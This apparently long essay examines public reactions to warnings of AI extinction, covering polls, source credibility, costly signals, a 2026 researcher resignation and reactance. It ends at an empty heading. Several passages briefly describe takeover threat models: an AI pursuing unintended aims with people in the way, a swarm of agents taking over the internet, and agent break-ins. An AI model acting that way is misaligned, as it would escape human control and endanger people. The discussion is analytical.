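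Fear of looking foolish also leads people to dismiss signs of danger. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who noticed it and carried on writing, only 10% did. Most of those who didn't report it said afterwards that they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. The actors' calm had changed what the students thought they were seeing, so they were not simply hiding their alarm.

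A reporter who privately took Yudkowsky seriously in March 2023 would have been in a similar position. The laughter made it seem that sensible people saw no danger, and the reporter's silence would have given everyone else the same impression. This could explain why the officials each worry about AI but say nothing.

### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Believers can be as careless with fiction as dismissers. In another 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time, people who heard about advanced AI responded first with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The fallacy is to treat a story as if it had actually happened. Authors choose events because they make a good story, so films can't show how often machines would rebel.

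Someone who argues that AI will turn on its makers because Skynet does in *The Terminator* commits the fallacy, and so does someone who argues that AI won't because that only happens in *The Terminator*. Both take the possibility they discuss from the film. Yudkowsky thought that using the film as a starting point did subtler damage. People who know it is fiction still start from it and adjust, usually by too little, and never consider possibilities that no one has filmed.

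In films, the machines often hate their makers or want to be free, and the human resistance has a chance of winning because the plot needs one. In MIRI's argument, the machine need not hate anyone. It pursues an aim its designers did not intend, and people are in the way. A viewer who thinks the danger is hatred might be reassured by a friendly chatbot, which would be a mistake if MIRI is right.

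In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, brought up the film in which "the robots came back and killed everybody" and said that people relate to it. But he was most worried about a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway. People can mention a film and still be reasoning from something in their own lives.

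### Testing the inference

Suppose someone argues that a claim is probably false because it resembles fiction. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what this argument needs:

P(true | resembles) / P(false | resembles) = P(true) / P(false) × P(resembles | true) / P(resembles | false)

The left side is the odds that the claim is true once we know that it resembles fiction. On the right, the first fraction is the odds before we considered the resemblance, and the second is how often true claims resemble fiction divided by how often false ones do. If the second fraction is below 1, the resemblance counts against the claim. If it is 1, the resemblance is irrelevant, and if it is above 1, the resemblance counts in the claim's favour. So dismissing a claim because it resembles fiction also requires the premise that false claims of this kind resemble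 fiction more often than true ones do.

Suppose engineers make 1,000 forecasts that a technology in development will transform society within decades, and 200 of them will come true. (All the numbers here are invented.) Novelists have written about nearly every powerful technology anyone can think of, so most of the forecasts will resemble some story whether or not they are correct. Say that 160 of the 200 true forecasts do (80%), and 720 of the 800 false ones (90%). A forecast that resembles fiction then has a 160 in 880 chance of being true, or 18%, compared with 20% for all the forecasts, so the resemblance is only very weak evidence against it.

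Now suppose there are 1,000 anonymous accounts of accidents in secret laboratories, and that 200 are again true. In one account, an android becomes conscious, falls in love with its maker and begs for help to escape. Real accidents seldom follow the plot of a film, but people who make up stories borrow from ones they know. If 4 of the 200 true accounts (2%) and 240 of the 800 false ones (30%) follow a familiar plot, the chance that an account with such a plot is true is 4 in 244, or less than 2%. In this case, the resemblance to fiction is strong evidence that the account is false, and a reader has good reason to dismiss it.

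The claim that people could lose control of advanced AI is mostly like the engineers' forecasts. It is broad, and there is so much fiction about intelligent machines that any claim about them, hopeful or alarming, will resemble some of it. A scenario with a named villain and a last-minute rescue is closer to the android story. Even if nobody copied it from a film, each extra detail makes it less likely to come true as told. If five details each have a 50% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all five come true is about 3%.

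Single examples don't settle the matter. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described "atomic bombs", drawing on a popular book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Anyone who dismissed the bomb in 1939 because it had appeared in a Wells novel would have missed that both the novel and the bomb drew on research on radioactivity. But Wells also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, whose inventions remain fictional. To estimate the second fraction, we would have to count failed predictions as well as successful ones, and nobody seems to have done this carefully for technological forecasts.

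Sceptics can make better use of the resemblance to science fiction by asking where researchers' worries came from. Many AI researchers grew up on science fiction, and Turing and Good both had connections with it. If stories made them worry, they would have worried whether or not the danger was real, so their worry is weaker evidence than it looks. This is a fair reason to give less weight to lists of famous signatories. It doesn't weaken the argument about aims and power, which anyone can check step by step without knowing what its author read. A sceptic also shouldn't count the resemblance twice, by starting from very low odds because the claim sounds like fiction and then lowering them further for the same reason.

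### Sceptics who weigh the claim

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The remark got a laugh and people often cite it as mockery, but it also contains an argument that the problem is too remote for anyone to do useful work on it yet. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there.

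Ng has since engaged with the claim and still rejects it. In 2023 Ng asked people who feared extinction to explain how it would happen, discussed the subject with Geoffrey Hinton, and reported seeing no plausible route. That December, Ng described an informal trial with OpenAI's GPT-4. Ng gave the model a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans cause them. Over many attempts it never used the command and instead chose measures such as a publicity campaign. The trial is weak evidence about more capable systems, but a different result would have counted against Ng's view. Ng has also accused large companies of promoting the fear of extinction to win rules that would burden smaller competitors. Ng may be right about the companies' motives, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

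Someone who weighs a claim can usually say which step they doubt and what would change their mind. The philosopher David Thorstad does so in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Many extinction scenarios rely on the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, in which improvements come faster and faster. Thorstad doubts that they would speed up, partly because ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks are another reason. If half of a research project's time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, doing everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.

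Those who reply usually accept that ideas get harder to find, and ask how quickly. Let r be the number of times performance doubles when research effort doubles. If AI systems supply the research effort, better performance means more effort. Each doubling of performance then arrives sooner than the last if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, in which case the intelligence explosion does not last.

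Bloom's 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so r for chips is roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though each doubling kept getting harder. AI systems could improve software without building new factories. The research group Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of program and found values above and below 1.

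The bottleneck objection still holds despite this reply, because AI experiments need chips and time. Those who fear catastrophe can answer that people might also lose control gradually, by handing over more and more decisions, without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's argument doesn't rule out disaster, but unlike ridicule, it gives reason to think the fastest scenarios are less likely and turns part of the dispute into a question about a number that people can measure.

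### Who still dismisses?

In the United States, few people now reject the danger outright. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Its headline overstates the result, because people who call a risk moderate are not necessarily terrified. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

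On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 11% were not concerned at all. When the pollsters asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

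Some of the jump from older polls to the 73% comes from the wording of the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. With the same wording, YouGov (2023) got 43% that November. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The newer wording, "could potentially threaten", is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end".

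YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best evidence of a real change. Between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). President Trump may have widened the gap by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" that month, after an AI researcher's public warning. But 60% of Trump's voters in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk.

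Opinion about the pace of AI has changed less. The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, the Associated Press reported. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share who thought it too fast at 63%. So the alarming news of the summer and early autumn seems to have added little to a worry most people already had. The parties may have moved apart on this question too. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought so.

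The policy people favor depends on the options a poll gives them. The *Politico* poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found a preference for slowing down over stopping.

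Few Americans trust the companies to make these choices for them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and 45% had none. A May poll by CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, though 71% also thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. Semafor reports a Bentley University and Gallup finding that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Even so, about half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders believed their warnings about extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

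None of these polls shows how many people still dismiss the danger as science fiction, because the pollsters did not ask for reasons. The 22% who see little or no risk presumably include some who have followed arguments like Thorstad's and some who have never thought about the matter. Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the alarm, since 63% of frequent users of AI tools in YouGov's April 2023 poll were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

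### Why stated concern may be shallow

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

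Part of the explanation is that agreeing with a pollster is easy. Someone who says yes because of a half-remembered film has weighed the claim no more than someone who laughs at it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. Some of the worry also isn't specific to AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without saying which, 41% were concerned.

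The answers also don't fit together well. In one poll the public fears extinction, while in another it expects AI to be scarcely better at science or business in ten years. In that same YouGov survey from spring 2026, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot, although extinction would affect both. While warnings about rogue agents filled the news in September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly below the 55% that Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) had reported in March. The Future of Life Institute's survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep", and the same seems roughly true of their fears.

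Voters may sincerely fear AI and still rank it low, because they may see nothing to be done about it or no one to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and Theusch, the truck driver, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control it. Weakly held opinions can also strengthen quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right was unpopular, but not how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022, until the Supreme Court ended it.

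## Who gives the warning, and whether people trust them

Opinions about AI may also strengthen when a warning comes from someone people trust. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years. In Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm*, a political blogger who was used to hearing such talk treated as hype admitted to having "no ability on my own to evaluate any of this". The blogger still concluded that the warnings were more than marketing, because many of the people developing the technology were seriously worried. Most of Coxon's readers couldn't check his forecast either, so they had to decide whether to trust him.

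### What makes a source credible

Psychologists usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker will honestly report what they know). One reason to trust a speaker is that they have nothing to gain from being believed.

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on four disputed questions and varied the supposed source. One article was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. A net 36% of readers moved toward its conclusion when it was attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, but there was no net movement when it was attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all four questions, trusted sources moved about 23% of readers and distrusted ones less than 10%. Four weeks later the gap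 had closed, apparently because the students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their source. In later experiments, this delayed effect appeared only under some conditions.

A speaker who argues against their own interest can be persuasive even with a bad reputation. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor discussed how much power courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

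Expertise doesn't transfer well between subjects. Someone who trains AI models knows how fast they are improving and what colleagues say about them informally, but may know no more than anyone else about how governments would respond to a dangerous system, and that response also affects whether people survive it.

### Costly signals and elite cues

Anyone can claim to be sincere, so people look for actions that an insincere person would be unwilling to take. Economists call these costly signals, following Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. In it, employers can't see which applicants are able. If a degree takes able people less effort, and only they find it worth getting, employers can use it to identify them even if the course taught nothing useful.

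The same reasoning applies to resignations. Let c be what someone gives up by resigning in protest, v the most a sincere person would give up to have the warning heard, and g what an insincere person could gain from the attention. If g < c < v, only sincere people resign. If g > c, insincere people would resign too, and we learn little from a resignation.

Field evidence suggests that people respond to such signals. In a 2018 study of a campaign for home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that volunteer organisers who had installed panels themselves recruited about 63% more households than organisers who hadn't. Those organisers may have been better recruiters anyway, but in follow-up experiments people took the installation as a sign that the organiser really believed in solar power. Such a signal is evidence that someone holds a belief, but it doesn't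 show that the belief is true, since people have made enormous sacrifices for false beliefs.

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or another prominent person about what to think. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that when leaders of all parties agree, people who follow the news move toward the shared view, and when leaders split, their attentive supporters split too. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested the effect of one leader, Donald Trump, in a 2019 paper. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several policies, so Barber and Pope could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal version and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held.

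### Coxon's warning and the response

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On Tuesday, 8 September, he wrote on the social network X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who chose sensible-sounding words for the press expressed fear in private.

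The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and the first post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. One person can view a post several times, so the audience was probably smaller than these figures.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on giving AI the aims its makers intend, replied about 80 minutes after the post about extinction. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Coxon and putting the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

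Others joined them over the next two days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to estimate the probability of extinction but called the pace terrifying. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

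By Wednesday evening Coxon was on CNN, saying he feared current models less than AI that improves itself. Geoffrey Hinton said on the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was reasonable. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI, telling a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment, data centres and the destruction of humanity (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). He said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms, but gave no reason to think they would keep a superintelligent system under control. He was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had sued over the Pentagon's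 decision to label it a supply-chain risk after the company asked for limits on military use of its models.

On Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his call for slower development. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, pointed out that Amodei and Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, were now giving similar warnings about the coming months.

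President Trump responded on Monday, 14 September, by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The same day, he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over speakerphone that robots would not take over. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. His supporters could therefore associate the warnings with his opponents without knowing anything about AI.

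Trump then stopped describing the danger as imaginary, but his opposition to strict rules changed much less. On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

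It is hard to say how much Trump's posts affected opinion. The gap between the parties on the pace of AI was wider in late September than in May, as we would expect if his supporters were following his cue. But different pollsters asked the questions, and Democrats were hearing cues from Sanders at the same time.

### Why this warning spread when earlier ones had not

Other people in the AI industry had already given warnings like Coxon's. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. That same year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the joint statement on extinction risk from AI.

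Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he never owned them. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This helps his credibility, but it can't explain the first wave of attention, because Mills published the news late on 9 September, when the opening post already had more than 115 million views. Readers knew from the start that he had given up his job, but a personal sacrifice doesn't guarantee a large audience. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting this to cost him most of his family's wealth, and his warning reached far fewer people.

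**Agreement from colleagues.** Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, compares Coxon with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient. Lemoine was also an insider, and lost his job, but Google rejected his claim and few of his colleagues supported it. Coxon's colleagues agreed with him within hours. In Zeteo's snapshot, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and the post he was endorsing had 24.1 million, though Coxon's opening post had far more. Each reply may also have made the next one easier, as in Granovetter's crowd, because researchers who had kept quiet about their fears could see that speaking up no longer made them unusual.

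*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that the summer's break-ins by AI agents gave the public a concrete example of AI getting out of control.

Forlini also thinks worries about jobs and data centres had made people more willing to listen. Someone who already resents a nearby data centre has a reason to share bad news about AI, whatever they think of superintelligence.

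The incidents and the economic worries could explain why a warning spread in 2026 and not in 2023, but they explain less well why it was Coxon's. OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own concerns that same week, when the public had the same worries and had seen the same news. Pachocki was more senior, but he hadn't resigned. Coxon used blunter language and gave television interviews almost immediately. From the evidence, I think agreement from colleagues mattered more than the lost equity, but Coxon's case alone isn't enough to establish that.

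Hourly figures from X could show whether views of the posts jumped after Hubinger's reply, the television interviews or the news about the equity. If economic worry drove the sharing, people near disputed data centres or in threatened jobs should have shared the posts more than others. If the security incidents mattered most, people who had heard of them should have been more receptive than similar people who hadn't.

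An experiment could better separate the explanations. Researchers could show thousands of people the same warning and randomly vary whether the author gave up equity, whether a colleague agrees, and whether a report of the incidents comes first. They could measure both whether people believe the warning and whether they are willing to share it, since people may share a post they don't believe.

Even a good experiment might not explain why Coxon's post took off. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which more than 14,000 people chose among unknown songs online. Some participants were split into eight groups and could see what others in their own group had downloaded. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could be hits in one group and flop in another. If Coxon had posted the same words a week earlier,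 they might have reached a small fraction of the audience.

### Marketing by the industry

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that build AI. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) calls apocalyptic talk a proven way to build hype and influence regulation. On this view, a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and so worth investing in. Tenbarge adds that such talk frightens the public while people suffer from pollution, faked nude images and disinformation. She also stresses how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Coxon put it at four months, but he had done similar research at OpenAI before that, so his short time at Anthropic is weak evidence about his expertise.

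In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler version of this argument, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. He argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists therefore assume that the people who make AI must know best about its dangers. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this view, Coxon's sincerity is beside the point, because a sincere person can still lack the relevant expertise.

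Each of the main speakers had something to gain or lose:

| Speaker | Position | Possible gain from being believed | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could soon kill everyone | Public standing, a new career | Job and Anthropic equity; some of the value of his OpenAI equity |
| Serving researchers | Coxon is right about the danger | Support for their own safety work | Some of the value of their equity; their employer's goodwill |
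| Amodei and Altman | Development should slow down | A reputation for responsibility; rules that burden smaller rivals | Growth and investment |
| Huang | The risks are overblown | Continued demand for Nvidia's chips | Reputation, if a disaster follows |
| Michael | Markets and cooperation can handle the harms | Faster military use of AI | Blame, if a disaster follows |
| Trump | The danger is a hoax | Credit for an AI boom | Votes of people who fear AI |

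The charge of commercial motive fits the chief executives best. They can profit from seeming both powerful and responsible, and from the kind of rules that Ng accused large companies of seeking. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Companies have supported regulation that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Philip Morris, for example, backed the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, which competitors nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

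But this warning doesn't seem to have been good for business. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning might complicate Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because of safety concerns, and stocks slipped on 14 September as investors considered a slower build-out. The charge could still hold over a longer period, since AI companies had raised enormous sums during years of talk about extinction.

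The charge fits the employees less well. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would really do so once the share sale made them rich. That is a fair question about Thomas, who gave up nothing by saying this. Coxon, however, had already given up his Anthropic equity. He kept his OpenAI shares, but his post accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so it is unlikely to have been publicity for the company.

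Ball's argument holds up better against these replies, but the claim that the industry imposed the story is too strong. Ball mentions earlier warnings from Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom was selling AI models. The fear extends beyond the leading companies. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and researchers who publish on AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

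Bender's point about expertise is most useful when applied to each of Coxon's claims separately. Coxon is a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, and several of them confirmed his account. His claim that the companies act irresponsibly needs documents or specific examples, which Forlini complains he did not supply. He even told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried about what the race would make it do. His forecast of extinction depends on arguments that outsiders can also examine, including security specialists, who have relevant experience of systems that misbehave. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that these specialists thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

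### A funded campaign against the industry

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, makes nearly the opposite accusation. According to Basu, Sacks has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that September's wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the coming elections and growing competition from open-source AI.

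Concern about AI has substantial funding. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Many such donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with the resources available. A voter might reasonably want to know about these ties before treating an adviser as neutral.

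Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, connects Coxon with that movement. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) alleges that Coxon feared AI before joining either company and acted as a member of an organised ideological group, but accepts that he is technically able and sincerely afraid. If Coxon did fear AI before he joined, his resignation is weaker evidence that something inside the companies alarmed him. He would be no less sincere, since people who fear a technology have reason to work on it and to leave if they think the work is going badly.

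Opponents of strict AI rules also have wealthy backers. In 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes such rules and started with more than $100 million in commitments. If funding discredited an argument, it would discredit both sides. The donors who fund warnings about AI are not simply opposed to the industry either, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

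To support the charge of a psyop, Sacks would need evidence of planning, such as payments to the people who posted or messages in which they agreed on what to say. Quick agreement among colleagues is weak evidence of planning, because people who work together and share a fear would also reply quickly. Coxon and Hubinger also disagreed about Anthropic. Hubinger agreed about the danger but defended the company, which Coxon had just accused of acting irresponsibly.

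## Defensive hostility to disruptive ideas

Calling a warning a hoax or a psyop is hostile, but hostility isn't always defensive. Suppose three people lose their tempers at a public hearing about a data centre. One has seen her electricity bill double and learned that the developer hid how much power the site would use. Another has read the planning documents and thinks the promised tax revenue is too small to make up for the noise. The third writes software for a living, hates the thought that a program might do it just as well, and calls everyone who works in AI a fraud.

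Only the third person's hostility is defensive, because it protects a livelihood and an identity from an unwelcome idea. The first resident also has an interest to protect, but she is angry about something the developer did, and her anger is justified if her facts are correct. The second has a reasoned objection, even if he makes it loudly.

Nobody can see motives directly, so a test has to rely on behaviour. We can ask whether the hostility changes when the evidence does, and whether it is directed at the claim or at the person making it. If meter readings showed that the data centre had not raised local bills, the first resident might get angry at the electricity company instead. The programmer, given contrary evidence, would probably find another reason to call the developers frauds.

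*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of research on how people avoid being persuaded, groups attacks on a message, its source and the tactics behind it under one strategy, "contesting". An attack on the source is relevant when a claim rests on that person's word, as Coxon's account of private conversations did, but not when anyone can check the argument.

Some reasoned opposition also doesn't depend on consequences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons separately from opposition that depends on factors such as civilian deaths or the risk of escalation. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person would not change their mind if the machine killed fewer civilians, and needn't be defensive. But a person is probably being defensive if they object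 because of civilian deaths and then find a new reason each time evidence undermines the previous one.

### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. When people believe they are free to do something and someone takes away or threatens that freedom, they feel an urge to get it back. They may want the forbidden thing more, dislike its replacement, or resent whoever imposed the rule.

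*Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) tested this outside the laboratory. On 1 January 1972, the county that includes Miami banned cleaning products containing phosphates to reduce water pollution. Some residents hoarded the old detergents or smuggled them in from neighbouring counties. Seven to nine weeks later, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami, and 45 in Tampa, where there was no ban, to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most. The Miami women gave higher ratings on all seven qualities, including stain removal (8.0 against 7.0 on an 11-point scale). They also agreed less strongly that government should play an important role in protecting water.

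The new detergents may have been worse, which would have made the old ones look better. So Mazis also compared women within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly removed the phosphates from all its brands, so 23 women could keep buying their usual brand, while 44 others had to switch. Both groups now used phosphate-free detergents, but the switchers rated them lower than the other women did, and 71% of the switchers thought the new detergents cost more to use, compared with 30% of the others. The switchers did not rate the old detergents higher than the others did, so they seem to have reacted mainly by disliking the replacement. The groups were small, and differences between brands may explain part of the gap.

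Reactance to messages is real but modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that language that threatened people's freedom made them angrier than milder language did (r = 0.21), and that angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23). The first correlation means that wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in anger. A campaigner who writes "governments must ban this now" will annoy some readers who would have tolerated "governments should consider a ban", but most of the hostility must have other causes.

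### System justification

John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji argued in 1994 that people are motivated to see the social and economic system they live under as fair and legitimate, even when it treats them badly. Believing this makes life less stressful. News that the system is heading for disaster threatens the belief, so people who hold it strongly have a reason to reject the news.

In 2010 Irina Feygina, Jost and Rachel Goldsmith tried to appeal to this motive. They had 41 students at New York University read a passage about how much their wellbeing depended on their country. Some then read that protecting the environment was patriotic and would preserve "the American way of life". Among students who did not read this message, those who defended the system more were less willing to act for the environment, but that link disappeared among students who did.

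Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, repeated the experiment with 567 American adults. The patriotic message changed the link between defending the system and signing petitions, but not the link between defending the system and people's intentions. Among fairly strong defenders of the system, 49% signed most of the petitions after the patriotic message, compared with 34% in the original control condition. Among people who defended the system little, the message seemed to backfire, as 47% signed most of the petitions after it, compared with 61% in the control condition. In further checks, the difference held up only for the most extreme defenders.

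System justification theory's boldest prediction was that disadvantaged people would often defend the system more than advantaged people do. Brandt's *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* tested this on surveys of about 152,000 people and found that the average effect was close to zero or in the opposite direction. *The System Justification Conundrum* (Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears, 2016) also disputes the theory's claim that the motive to defend the system works against people's personal and group interests. The more modest idea, that people who think the system is fair resist news that reflects badly on it, has held up better. Kim and colleagues found the expected link among people who had read no message.

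### Solution aversion

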